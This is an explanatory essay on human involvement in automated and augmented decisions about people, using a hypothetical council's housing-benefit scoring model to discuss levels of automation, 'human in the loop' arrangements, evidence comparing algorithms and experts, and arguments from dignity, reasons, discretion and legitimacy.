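# Human Involvement in Automated and Augmented Decisions: Agency, Oversight and Accountability

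## What counts as an automated or augmented decision

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people that officials, managers, lenders and doctors used to make case by case, such as who gets a benefit, a loan, a job interview, a hospital bed or bail. Some of this software acts alone, while some only produces a score or recommendation for a person who then decides. Critics of both kinds worry about bias, error and the lack of anyone to complain to. Wilson, Swana and colleagues observe in *Humanwashing* (2026) that the most common reassurance is that there is a "human in the loop". That phrase covers very different arrangements, some of which protect people much better than others.

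An automated decision is a decision about a person that takes effect without anyone weighing that person's case. An augmented decision is one that a person makes after seeing a system's score, ranking or recommendation. The affected person is the person the decision is about. A reviewer checks a single output before it takes effect and can change it. Such a change is an override. An overseer monitors a system over many decisions and intervenes when it goes wrong.

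### Decisions, scores and rules

An imaginary council decides 10,000 claims a year for housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes pay their rent. Claimants send in payslips, bank statements and a tenancy agreement. A statistical model, which an outside firm built from past claims, gives each new claim a score from 0 to 100, the estimated percentage chance that a full check would find the claimant ineligible. The council has set a threshold of 70, so the software marks claims that score below 70 "pay" and all others "refuse". Each year, 1,000 claims are marked "refuse".

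The score is a prediction about how things are or will turn out, and it can be right or wrong. At a score of 72, the council could still refuse, ask for another payslip, send someone to visit, or pay now and check later. The decision is the step that selects one of these actions. Two councils using the same model can treat this tenant differently if one sets its threshold at 70 and the other at 80.

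Even a very good prediction leaves open the choice of how to act on it. If the model's estimates are accurate, three in ten of the claimants who score exactly 70 are entitled to the money, and the council refuses all ten. Past claims cannot settle whether that is tolerable, because it depends on how bad it is to leave an entitled family without money for rent compared with paying someone who does not qualify.

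Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution for this sort of reason. In the council's case, the prediction is the score of 72, the recommendation is the word "refuse" on a screen, the decision is the settling of the claim, and the execution is the letter and the withheld payment. Software can run all four in under a second, which makes it easy to miss that somebody made a choice months earlier, for everybody at once, by setting the threshold at 70.

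Unlike a prediction, a fixed rule leads careful clerks to the same result. If a scheme excludes anyone with savings above £16,000 and an applicant's bank statement shows £21,000, two careful clerks will both refuse the application. A few lines of code can apply the same rule, and the resulting refusal is an automated decision even though no AI is involved. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, takes the same broad view. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) covers systems that run on predefined rules as well as those that learn from data.

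Applying a rule can still require judgment. For example, someone has to decide whether money that a claimant holds for her disabled sister counts as savings. Either a clerk decides this for the case at hand, or a programmer has already decided it for all cases, perhaps without noticing. The threshold ("refuse at 70 or above") is also a rule, but it applies to an estimate drawn from how other people's claims turned out. A claimant can dispute the savings figure with a bank statement, but it is much less obvious what document would rebut a score of 72.

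### Four stages, each automated to its own degree

Few systems are either fully automated or fully manual. The standard way to describe the range comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which gives designers a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. In the council's case, these stages are collecting the payslips and bank records in a file, turning the file into a score, choosing "pay" or "refuse", and sending the letter.

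Each stage can have a low or a high degree of automation. For the degrees, Parasuraman and colleagues used a ten-step scale that Sheridan had helped to devise in the 1970s. It fits the choosing stage most naturally:

| Level | Who does what | A claim that scores 72 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person works without help | An officer reads the file and decides |
| 2–3 | The computer lists all the options, or a few | The screen shows "pay", "refuse" and "ask for documents" |
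| 4 | The computer suggests one option | The screen shows "refuse"; the officer decides and writes the letter |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The officer clicks and the letter goes |
| 6 | The computer acts after a set time unless the person vetoes | The letter goes after 48 hours unless an officer stops it |
| 7–9 | The computer acts, and a person may hear of it afterwards | The letter goes; an officer may get a notice |
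| 10 | The computer chooses and acts with no part for a person | The letter goes |

The degree of automation can differ sharply between stages of one system. *REsCUE*, a tool for executive coaches, picks out unusual moments in a client's behaviour during a session. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) places it at level 10 for gathering and analysis but at level 1 for choosing and acting, because the coach works out what each moment means and what to ask next. By contrast, the paper places a cockpit alarm that says "pull up!" at level 4 for choosing, because it proposes one action and leaves the pilot to take it.

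An augmented decision usually involves a lot of automation in the early stages and little when the choice is made. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found this pattern in many of the systems it covered, such as tools that find students in need of help. The software did the whole analysis, and the user only had to agree or disagree with a recommendation. The survey faults the studies because none had asked users which parts of the work they wanted automated, although Parasuraman and colleagues recommend that designers start by identifying which parts need automation.

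Early steps in a process also limit what a person can do later. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) treats a person and a system as two linked processors of information, where the results of one side's analysis can become an input to the other's. If the council's software drops a landlord's letter while assembling a file, the officer can still choose either outcome but will decide without seeing that letter. The EDPS makes a similar point about recommendations in general, which rest on earlier steps that determine which data matter and what follows from them. It uses the researcher Ben Wagner's term "quasi-automation" for human decisions influenced by such recommendations. It advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system to treat that system as if it ran on its own.

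### Three ways to refuse a claim

Suppose software gives a tenant's claim a score of 72. In the simplest arrangement, the software then refuses the claim and sends her a letter overnight. This is an automated decision because no person has considered her case.

The council could instead require an officer to sign every refusal. The officer sees the file, the score and the word "refuse", and can override. This is an augmented decision on paper, but whether it is one in practice depends on what the officer does with the file. Reviewing 1,000 refusals a year takes about 83 hours at five minutes each, or a little over eight hours at thirty seconds each. In thirty seconds, an officer can read little more than a name and a score. If nobody has weighed the case, the decision is still automated, even though an officer signed it. (Data protection law has its own test for when a decision is "solely"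 automated.) The officer also sees only refusals. The council pays the other 9,000 claims without anyone reading them, so most of its decisions remain automated, including any mistaken payments.

Alternatively, the refusals go out automatically and a manager gets monthly figures on claims received, the share refused and complaints. If the share refused jumps from 10 to 18 per cent, the manager can raise the threshold or switch the model off. That makes the manager an overseer, who may be one of several layers of oversight for the whole system. For the tenant who scored 72, though, this is no different from the overnight letter, because the manager never opens her file and any correction will reach only later claimants. The manager may not even see a problem in the figures, since 84 refusals in March look normal beside 82 in February even if the wrong claims were refused.

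### In, on and over the loop

People who work on these systems have a shorthand for such arrangements. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, which Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) published for companies in 2020, defines it clearly. With a human in the loop, the system only provides recommendations or input, and no decision goes ahead without an affirmative act by the human. With a human out of the loop, the system carries out its decisions and nobody can override them. A human over the loop, or on the loop (the PDPC treats the two as the same), supervises the system and can take over when something unexpected happens. The signing officer is in the loop, the manager is roughly over it, and the overnight letter goes out with the human out of the loop.

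*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), which is about programs that write software with little supervision, uses "out of the loop" more loosely. It applies the term to the human when the program acts alone "with occasional guidance".

Wilson and colleagues trace the image of the loop to Sheridan's early drawings of remotely operated machines, in which signals ran from sensors to a controller and instructions ran back to the moving parts. An operator connected to that circuit was literally in a loop. They distinguish this control loop from an information loop, as when a colleague asks to be kept in the loop and expects to hear the news but not to act on it. The council's manager receives information by default and acts only occasionally, while the officer exercises control with every signature. But neither is part of a circuit, because housing benefit doesn't have one. Papers go in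 and a letter comes out, but news of what happens to a refused tenant does not routinely return to where the information came from. Wilson and colleagues would keep the metaphor for systems that learn from a person's corrections and drop it for deployed decision systems.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) keeps the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" but defines them by cause and effect. A person is in the loop, acting as a gate, if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop, acting as a switch, if decisions come out by default but the person could stop or change them. If the council's officer were off sick for a week, no refusals would go out if each needed a signature, but all of them would if the officer instead had 48 hours to stop each letter. The ten-step scale places these arrangements next to each other, at levels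 5 and 6, and Baum and Laux object that it treats a change in kind as one more increment. The objection seems right, at least from the tenant's side, since much of what she needs to know is what happens when the office is busy.

It also matters whether a person reviews a decision before or after it takes effect, however long the delay. The manager who reads March's figures in April can affect only future decisions. If the council held all refusals until that monthly review, the manager could still stop them, and Baum and Laux would class this with real-time monitoring.

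The test also shows that "in the loop" is incomplete unless we specify the decision. The officer is a gate for refusals but has no part in payments. The PDPC's example of a human over the loop is a driver with a satnav, who picks one of several routes and can change it on the way. By Baum and Laux's test, the driver seems to act as a gate when picking the route and as a switch when changing it later.

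None of this establishes what the person can do. The PDPC's definition of "in the loop" treats a required human act and a human who retains "full control" as the same thing, but a person can perform the act without having that control. The officer with thirty seconds per file performs the act on every refusal and controls very little. Baum and Laux acknowledge that, in their own categories too, a person in the right position still needs the capacity, information and authority to use it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which adopts their scheme, adds that a gate passed as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

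Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Client advisers had the authority to override the algorithm, but the EDPS reports that heavy workloads, too little training and a lack of clear guidance on when to override made this difficult. In some offices, managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

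Two officers with the same role in a decision may use a model's score differently. One reads the file and forms a view before looking at the score, while the other sees the score first and reads the file in light of it. Only the first brings a judgement formed independently of the model, which is often the reason for having a person there. Because of differences like this, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, urge regulators to choose among the many roles a human might play before placing one in a system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) takes a technical approach and finds that the label "human-in-the-loop" covers many different designs, which can fail in ways the human cannot prevent.

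Besides where to place a person in the process, the council has three questions to settle. Should a score decide housing-benefit claims at all, given what a wrong refusal does to a tenant and what she may be owed? If a person takes part, what must that person read, understand and be free to change for their involvement to be real? And who must answer for a wrong refusal: the officer, the manager, the councillors who approved the system, or the firm that built it? A 2025 post on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, doubts that the signature settles this last question, asking whether a human's mere presence implies accountability or is largely symbolic.

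## Does automation make decisions better?

The usual case for letting software decide is about results. In steps, it runs like this:

1. Statistical rules predict at least as well as experts.
2. They treat like cases alike.
3. They cost less than people.
4. Better predictions make better decisions.

If all four steps hold, an organisation that makes decisions by score alone will get more of them right for less money. Someone could accept every step and still think, for other reasons, that a tenant is owed a hearing from a human. The evidence is strongest on prediction and weakest on the step from prediction to decision.

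### Rules against experts

Researchers have compared formulas with expert judgment for about a century. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) starts with Ernest Burgess, a sociologist who worked with the Illinois parole board in the 1920s. Burgess listed 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job, and gave each prisoner a point for each one that applied. Only one of the 68 men with 16 points or more committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Two prison psychiatrists also made forecasts and, unlike Burgess, could answer "uncertain". When they predicted that a man would keep his parole, they were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for Burgess. When they predicted that he would break it, they were right 30 and 51 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for Burgess.

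The psychologist Paul Meehl collected a dozen more such studies in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) and found that formulas seldom did worse than experts and often did much better. Later reviews have found the same. Grove and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons in 2000. The formula did better by roughly five percentage points or more in 46 per cent of them, the two were within about five points of each other in 48 per cent, and the experts did clearly better in fewer than 6 per cent. Similar performance is enough to justify using the formula if it is also cheaper.

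Meehl limited his claim to questions with a short list of possible answers, gave the statistical rule and the human expert the same information, and judged both by their average success. Recht thinks that judging by average success nearly guarantees the statistical rule will do at least as well. Suppose 100 housing-benefit claimants have identical files, and a full check would find 30 of them ineligible. A common way to score a forecast p is to square its distance from the outcome (1 for ineligible, 0 for eligible), so lower scores are better. The average score is then 0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p², which is lowest, at 0.21, when p is 0.3, the actual rate. An officer who tries to name the 30 from identical files can only guess, and guessing scores about 0.42. As long as future claimants resemble past ones, no forecast from the same file can reliably beat the past rate.

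An officer might still do better than the formula by knowing something that the file leaves out. In Meehl's example, a table of past behaviour gives a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Meehl proposed counting how often experts are right when they claim to have spotted such an exception, and ignoring them if the table still does better. That seems fair, but his result doesn't cover an officer who can phone the landlord, because the officer and the formula no longer have the same information.

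### The bail study

The best-known modern comparison of human and machine decisions concerns bail. American judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used records from New York City to test whether a machine-learning model would make better decisions. Under the law there, judges were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court, so the model predicted that risk.

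Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers could estimate this from the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. But a judge sees things that the record omits, such as how a defendant behaves in the courtroom, and may have jailed the riskier of two people with identical records.

The researchers also ran a test that used only known outcomes. Cases reach New York judges more or less at random, so judges have similar caseloads, but some release far more people than others. The researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had the model pick the riskiest of them to jail, until the total share jailed matched a stricter judge's. Any difference in missed court dates therefore came from whether the model or the stricter judge chose the extra people to jail. The model's choices would have led to fewer missed court dates.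 This test can show how well the model picks extra people to jail, but not whether it could safely release people whom even lenient judges jailed.

In a further simulation that did fill in the missing outcomes, the model could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or reduce the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 per cent with no more missed dates. These figures are for a model that decides alone. In practice, judges who receive risk scores often depart from those scores.

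The products that courts buy also differ from research models. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, cite an experiment on COMPAS, a commercial risk score that many US courts use. People with little or no experience of criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, and a simple formula with two inputs was nearly as accurate, although COMPAS had access to 137 inputs.

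### Language models and judges

All of these systems worked from a few columns of data. Current language models can read the whole file, which makes it easier to meet Meehl's condition that the information be in a form a machine can use.

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case that 61 US federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. A woman is badly hurt in a car her friend was driving, and the judge must decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies. Kansas caps her damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, while Nebraska would allow her the full $750,000. The experimenters varied where the accident happened, which state's court heard the case, and which friend seemed more sympathetic. GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer every time. The judges, who had 50 minutes and all the briefs, did so 52 per cent of the time, which is close to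 chance. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent, and only older models without step-by-step reasoning did slightly worse than the judges.

In a recent blinded study reported by Lawfare, a US legal publication, contract law professors preferred AI answers to those of their peers. Results from even a year earlier were less favourable to AI. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), judges marked models on the qualifying exam for a Polish appeals body, and the best model, GPT-4.1, scored 37 out of 100.

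This result may not fully carry over to real decisions. Posner and Saran count any departure from the expected legal answer as an error, but in half of the versions the law was a flexible standard, and some judges may have been using the discretion it allowed. In their earlier *Judge AI* (2026), a model followed precedent about as closely as law students did and more closely than experienced judges. Posner and Saran leave open whether that makes it a better or worse judge. The car-accident case was also hypothetical, and its facts were already established. The experiment therefore did not test fact-finding, which a housing-benefit claim often depends on, for example when deciding whether a tenancy agreement is genuine.

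Medical comparisons can mislead because patient records include what doctors did when they were worried, such as ordering tests or calling in colleagues. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) explains that a model can use these actions to predict illness well without spotting anything before the doctors do.

### Like cases alike

Human decisions vary a great deal depending on who makes them. TRAC, a US research organisation that analyses government records, tracks how immigration judges rule on asylum claims. In the six years to August 2025, it found the widest gap in San Francisco, where one judge granted 97.1 per cent of claims and another granted 4.8 per cent. Some of this gap reflects differences in the cases, as TRAC notes that judges differ in how many of their applicants have lawyers, where the applicants come from and how many are detained. The car-accident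 experiment provides clearer evidence because the experimenters wrote the files themselves, and the judges' rulings still looked close to random. Mullainathan, an economist who also worked on the bail study, adds that the same judge treats similar cases differently from one day to the next.

But agreement is weak evidence that decisions are right. Immigration judges denied 94 per cent of asylum cases in June 2026 (TRAC, 2026). At that rate, they have much less room to differ from one another than they had before, whether or not the denials were correct.

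A fixed formula always gives the same score for the same inputs, but a language model may not. Posner and Saran cite tests in which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 repeatedly picked the winner of the same legal dispute. Some gave unstable answers on up to half of the questions, even with the randomness setting at zero. Those models are old, and GPT-5 showed no such inconsistency in the car-accident case, but an organisation would still need to test for it.

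### The same mistake everywhere

Twenty officers make different mistakes, so a tenant whom one officer misjudges might do better with another. A single model that misjudges her will do so in the same way each time she applies. If other organisations use the same model, she may face the same mistake there too. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls this effect "outcome homogenization".

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in data from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants through online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each job, a model compared how applicants played with how current employees played, and marked an average of 41.8 per cent of applications "do not recommend". An employer with thousands of applicants was unlikely to look at those any further.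 Among people who applied for ten jobs, 4 per cent got this result all ten times, more than chance would produce. In simulations, applicants had to apply for 25 jobs to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

The data also show that an average can hide disparities between groups. US regulators become concerned about discrimination when a group's selection rate falls below four-fifths of the rate for the group selected most often. No racial group fell below that threshold when all jobs were combined. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each job separately, about one in ten disadvantaged Black applicants by this standard, even though pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model.

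Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the worry about exclusion is overdone. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be left without work whether the employers share one algorithm or use 90. Someone who comes second at one firm can come first at the next, because the winner has left the pool. A shared algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find and remove. They take an objection about information more seriously. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed mathematically that employers can make worse hires overall by sharing one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what each would have used alone. Different methods make different errors, and sharing one method loses that variety. Combining many algorithms could restore it, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is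 practical. Buying from different suppliers may not be enough, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different language models tend to go wrong on the same cases.

The point about a fixed number of jobs does not apply to housing benefit. When the council wrongly refuses a tenant, nobody else gets the money, so every wrong refusal adds to the number of people who go without. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if employers hired everyone above a set score, fewer people would find work under a shared algorithm. They dismiss this for jobs because it assumes that extra jobs appear from nowhere. But the number of housing benefit awards is not fixed, because everyone who qualifies can claim.

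### What automation saves

Software costs little per decision. Upstart, a US lender, says it makes over 75 per cent of its loan decisions with no person involved. Wang and colleagues argue that people need a way to challenge wrong decisions, and that doing this properly reduces the savings because someone has to explain the result, show applicants the data behind it and review their appeals. In their view, none of the eight systems they studied did this well enough, which suggests that part of the savings came from omitting this work.

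As a hypothetical example, if officers spend half an hour on each of the council's 10,000 claims, the work takes 5,000 hours a year. If software takes over and 300 of the 1,000 refused tenants appeal, at four hours each, the appeals take 1,200 hours. The council still saves 3,800 hours, about a quarter less than it would without appeals. This calculation leaves out the harm a wrong refusal does to the tenant, which can be enormous. In the Dutch welfare scandal, as Wang and colleagues recount, a predictive algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against 30,000 parents, many of whom had no way to correct the data. The prime minister and his cabinet resigned over the scandal.

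### From a better prediction to a better decision

Kleinberg and several co-authors have argued that many public decisions are like deciding whether to take an umbrella, in that a good forecast is all anyone needs to make them well. Wang and colleagues say they have not found any real decision for which this is true.

Wang and colleagues criticize what they call predictive optimization, the use of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting something about their future. Software that applies a written benefit rule falls outside the definition. The council's score is a borderline case because it estimates what a check would find now rather than what the tenant will do later, but most of the objections still apply to it. From 387 articles and reports, Wang and colleagues identified 47 uses of predictive optimization and studied eight closely. They found at least partial evidence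 of seven flaws in all eight. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default and that developers should have to show otherwise.

A prediction can be accurate and still be a bad guide to action. One model correctly predicted that hospital patients with asthma had a lower risk of readmission. Their risk was lower because doctors tended to put them in intensive care, where they got better treatment. A hospital that gave them less care because of the prediction would have removed the cause of the low risk. Decisions can also change the outcome that a model predicts. Setting a higher bail because of a high risk score can make reoffending more likely, and charging a risky borrower more can make repayment harder. A risk score also does not show whom an intervention would help. Two students may be equally likely to drop out, one because she is failing and the other because she is moving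 to another city, but tutoring would help only the first.

The model may also predict the wrong thing. Developers need an outcome that somebody has recorded, and it is often only a stand-in for what the user cares about. Wang and colleagues give these examples:

| System | What the user wants to know | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk if a defendant is free before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court |
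| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Whether a child is being mistreated | Foster care, or repeated referrals within two years |
| ImpactPro | How much medical help a patient needs | Healthcare costs |
| Upstart | Whether a borrower is creditworthy | Repayment or future salary |

ImpactPro, from the US company Optum, scores patients to help decide who gets extra care. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The score predicted the cost of care, and less money had been spent on Black patients, so more accurate cost predictions would not have fixed the disparity. The researchers calculated that removing it would raise the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

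Some errors are unavoidable, and they may affect some groups more than others. Suppose the council's model gives only two scores, 10 and 80, and both are accurate for every group. In two groups of 1,000 claimants, 200 people in the first score 80, compared with 100 in the second. If the council refuses everyone who scores 80, it wrongly refuses 40 of the 760 entitled people in the first group (5.3 per cent) and 20 of the 830 in the second (2.4 per cent). When groups differ in how often people are ineligible, accurate scores generally cannot make these rates equal unless prediction is perfect. Wang and colleagues also doubt that anyone can predict people's lives very precisely, and they note that models often perform worse in new places. The health-records company Epic advertised an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis warning tool, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but researchers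 measured it at 0.63 in a 2021 study.

One reply is that people have the same faults. Judges never learn what the people they jailed would have done if released, and officers rely on proxies too. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to return to unaided human judgment. Wang and colleagues agree that human judgment is noisy and biased, but they also consider other alternatives, such as simple written rules and lotteries among everyone who meets a minimum standard. A machine-learning system would need to do better than these as well.

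Developers can also fix some of the flaws. Obermeyer's team worked with the makers of ImpactPro on a version that predicted a mix of health and cost, which removed most of the bias they had measured. Researchers can run trials to find out what an intervention does. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that it takes more data and often years of waiting, so prediction loses its appeal as a cheap, ready-made product.

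Bail is perhaps the closest thing to an umbrella problem, where a good prediction is enough to make the decision, because a defendant in jail can hardly skip court. But the model compares only jail and release, so it cannot be used to identify which defendants would appear if the court helped them get there.

A more accurate model may also leave decisions unchanged. If a new model moves a tenant's score from 72 to 78, the council still refuses her because both scores are above the threshold of 70. The decision changes only if her score crosses the threshold, and the value of that change depends on what then happens to her. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) similarly criticizes medical researchers for usually treating prediction as a goal in itself rather than as a means of choosing treatments.

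Wang and colleagues seem right about who should carry the burden of proof when a public body makes serious decisions about people who can't go elsewhere. They don't show that every system used for such decisions fails, and they accept that low-stakes uses, such as choosing who sees a travel advert, need much less justification.

### When the argument works

The argument that automation improves outcomes is convincing when there are few possible answers and the file contains nearly everything that matters, so an officer who made further enquiries could add little. The model also has to predict what the organisation cares about, and someone has to know how the resulting action affects people, either because it is obvious or because they have tested it. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes that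 organisations work through questions of this kind before they build anything.

The system should also beat every alternative, including a formula simple enough to work out by hand, on the organisation's own recent cases. Somebody has to keep checking it, too. Recht notes that medical risk scores can go unchanged for decades even though they stop working well within years.

The council's system refuses every claim that scores above 70 without a full check. The score estimates what that check would find, so it is a sensible way to choose whom to check but not a sufficient reason to refuse a claim. If the 1,000 flagged claims have an average score of 80, and the scores are accurate, about 200 of those tenants are entitled to the money. The council could instead check all 1,000 claims and refuse only those that fail. It should also check a random sample of the other 9,000, because officers may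 have mainly checked people they already suspected, in which case the model would have learned little about anyone else.

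## Reasons to be judged by a person

Suppose the council improves its software until it checks every claim in full and makes fewer mistakes than the officers. If only results matter, the officers can stop deciding claims. People who still want an officer to decide usually make arguments that don't depend on the officer being more accurate. They appeal to the tenant's dignity, the council's duty to give her reasons, the need for exceptions, or the question of who holds public power.

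Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts all of these reasons. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he looked for a justification for a general right to a human decision whenever an American public body grants a benefit or uses coercion, and found none.

### Dignity

On this view, a person can expect others to treat her as an individual with a history and a will of her own. A score is based on what other people did, so deciding by the score alone wrongs her even if the decision turns out to be correct. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek et al., 2018) takes its title from an interviewee who made this complaint.

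Pope Leo XIV (2026), in a speech on 30 October, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, said that people whom the authorities put on a list of suspects or in a border-control database risk becoming a mere piece of data. He concluded that some decisions must never be delegated, and that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under effective, informed and responsible human oversight. Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks*, reports that Leo also urged governments to move towards banning autonomous weapons. According to Hale (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV to the World's Governments*, Leo had said in August that it was a serious problem that people were entrusting decisions about human life to machines.

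The Pope makes two different demands. If nobody may delegate a decision, a person has to make it. His demand for oversight could require much less, such as a manager reading monthly figures, though "effective" and "informed" presumably rule out the least demanding forms. The Italian text uses *controllo*, which can mean checking or control.

Huq's main objection is that people generalise too. For example, an officer who distrusts claims from one street is judging a tenant by her neighbours. A human decision can also be humiliating, because a powerful stranger goes through the tenant's failings and may simply dislike her. Some people would rather deal with a machine. Huq also finds the word "dignity" too vague to settle much, and cites a survey that found five meanings in US Supreme Court opinions.

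These points show that a human presence is not enough to secure dignity. They are weaker objections to the narrower claim that a decision to blame someone should rest on evidence about that person. In an example Huq discusses, a laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, and a friend who is looking at the screen both believe it is blue now, but only the friend's belief would have been different if the screen had been another colour.

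If nine in ten drivers on a street overstay their parking, the council could fine every driver there and be right 90 per cent of the time, but it would also fine those who left on time. A photograph of a car beside an expired ticket is evidence about that particular driver. A camera system that issues fines from such photographs therefore treats drivers better than a warden who relies on the statistic. Huq accepts that the difference between individual evidence and statistics matters for deterrence and perhaps for blame, but he sees no objection to using statistics for predictions, such as whether a defendant will come back to court.

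### Reasons

Someone who uses power over another person owes that person a justification, not just an explanation of how the result came about. Suppose the tenant who scored 72 asks why she was refused. The software might show that her score rose because her income varied from month to month and she moved twice last year, and claimants like that often failed a full check. That explains the score but doesn't justify the refusal, because no rule denies housing benefit to people who move twice. "Your savings are above the limit" would be a justification. It should also come from someone who will listen to her answer and can change their mind.

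Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, quote the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron on why it matters that people are heard. He holds that legal procedures show people respect by treating them as having their own view of how the law applies to them.

Huq replies that governments often act without giving reasons, as when the police stop someone in the street or the Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. He also thinks machine decisions do have reasons, but the reasoning happens earlier, when people choose the data, the outcome to predict and the threshold with purposes in mind. Human judges also cannot always say what led them to a decision.

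The reasoning behind a system's design can explain why the council treats claimants in general as it does, but the tenant is asking about her own case. Officials often give no reasons, but that may just mean that they often behave badly.

This argument is harder to apply to language models. A current model can apply the savings rule to a claimant's bank statement, explain a refusal in writing, and change its decision when she sends a missing page. That gives her most of what an officer would have given her. She still lacks a person who takes responsibility for the reason, but the council could provide one without having that person decide every claim.

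So the argument is a much stronger objection to deciding by score alone than to using software. An officer who refuses the tenant because she scored 72 can give her no better reason than the automated decision did.

### Discretion

The people who write rules can't foresee every case. A tenant might miss the deadline for sending her payslips because she is in hospital. The council can add an exception for hospital stays, but the next tenant might be late because her landlord changed the locks with her papers inside. However many exceptions the council adds, some deserving case will fall outside them, so someone must be able to set the rule aside. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle, and may never be. They also think that automation gives more weight to whatever is easy to count, which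 changes the decision.

Being judged by a person helps only if that person can make exceptions. Guillaud (2026), in *De la pantomime du contrôle humain*, retells a story from the researcher Antonio Aloisi, who was on standby for a flight that an airline's algorithm had overbooked. The staff gave the two free seats to the first two people on the list without considering anyone's circumstances, because that was the procedure. Aloisi described the staff as merely speaking for the algorithm.

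Huq objects that discretion has a bad record. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal judges no longer had to follow the sentencing guidelines, a simple set of rules for calculating punishments. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. Research also found that probation officers' overrides made a risk tool's predictions less accurate. Huq adds that where the law is a closed rule, such as a savings limit, unexpected facts are irrelevant by design. Mercy in such a case is a favour, which is an odd basis for a right.

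The probation research is about prediction, so it doesn't settle whether people should be able to make exceptions. The officer who excuses the hospital patient knows that she missed the deadline and decides that it shouldn't count against her. The sentencing evidence is more troubling, because judges were deciding what punishment was fair and disagreed more once they had more freedom. An organisation that allows exceptions should record the reasons for them and check who gets them. It can also rewrite a rule that keeps producing bad results, although the change may come too late to help the tenant who exposed the problem.

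Software might one day make good exceptions to rules. GPT-5's perfect score in the car-accident experiment doesn't show that it can, because the experiment tested whether it followed the law, not whether it could identify when to depart from a rule.

### Legitimacy

Public power belongs to the public, who hand it to particular people through elections and laws and can take it back. If a council refuses every claimant whom an outside firm's model scores at 70 or above, the firm has in effect decided who gets public money, and nobody elected the firm. This would be wrong even if the firm decided well, just as a neighbour who walked into the town hall and began settling claims would have no right to do so, however accurately they did it.

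One reply is that councillors can vote to use the model, just as they vote to hire officers. Automation may even bring decisions closer to what voters chose, because software can apply a rule as written, whereas a clerk may quietly bend it.

That reply works if the councillors know what they are approving. The threshold of 70 determines how many entitled families the council will refuse. If the firm picked it and nobody debated it, a vote to buy the software hardly counts as a vote for the threshold. So legitimacy usually requires elected people to make a proper decision about the system, but it does not require a person in each case.

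The law gives some powers to particular people who can't pass them on. Huq notes that if the US Constitution stops a judge from taking over a jury's job, it presumably stops a machine too. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court held that a risk score must not be the determining factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely in the community.

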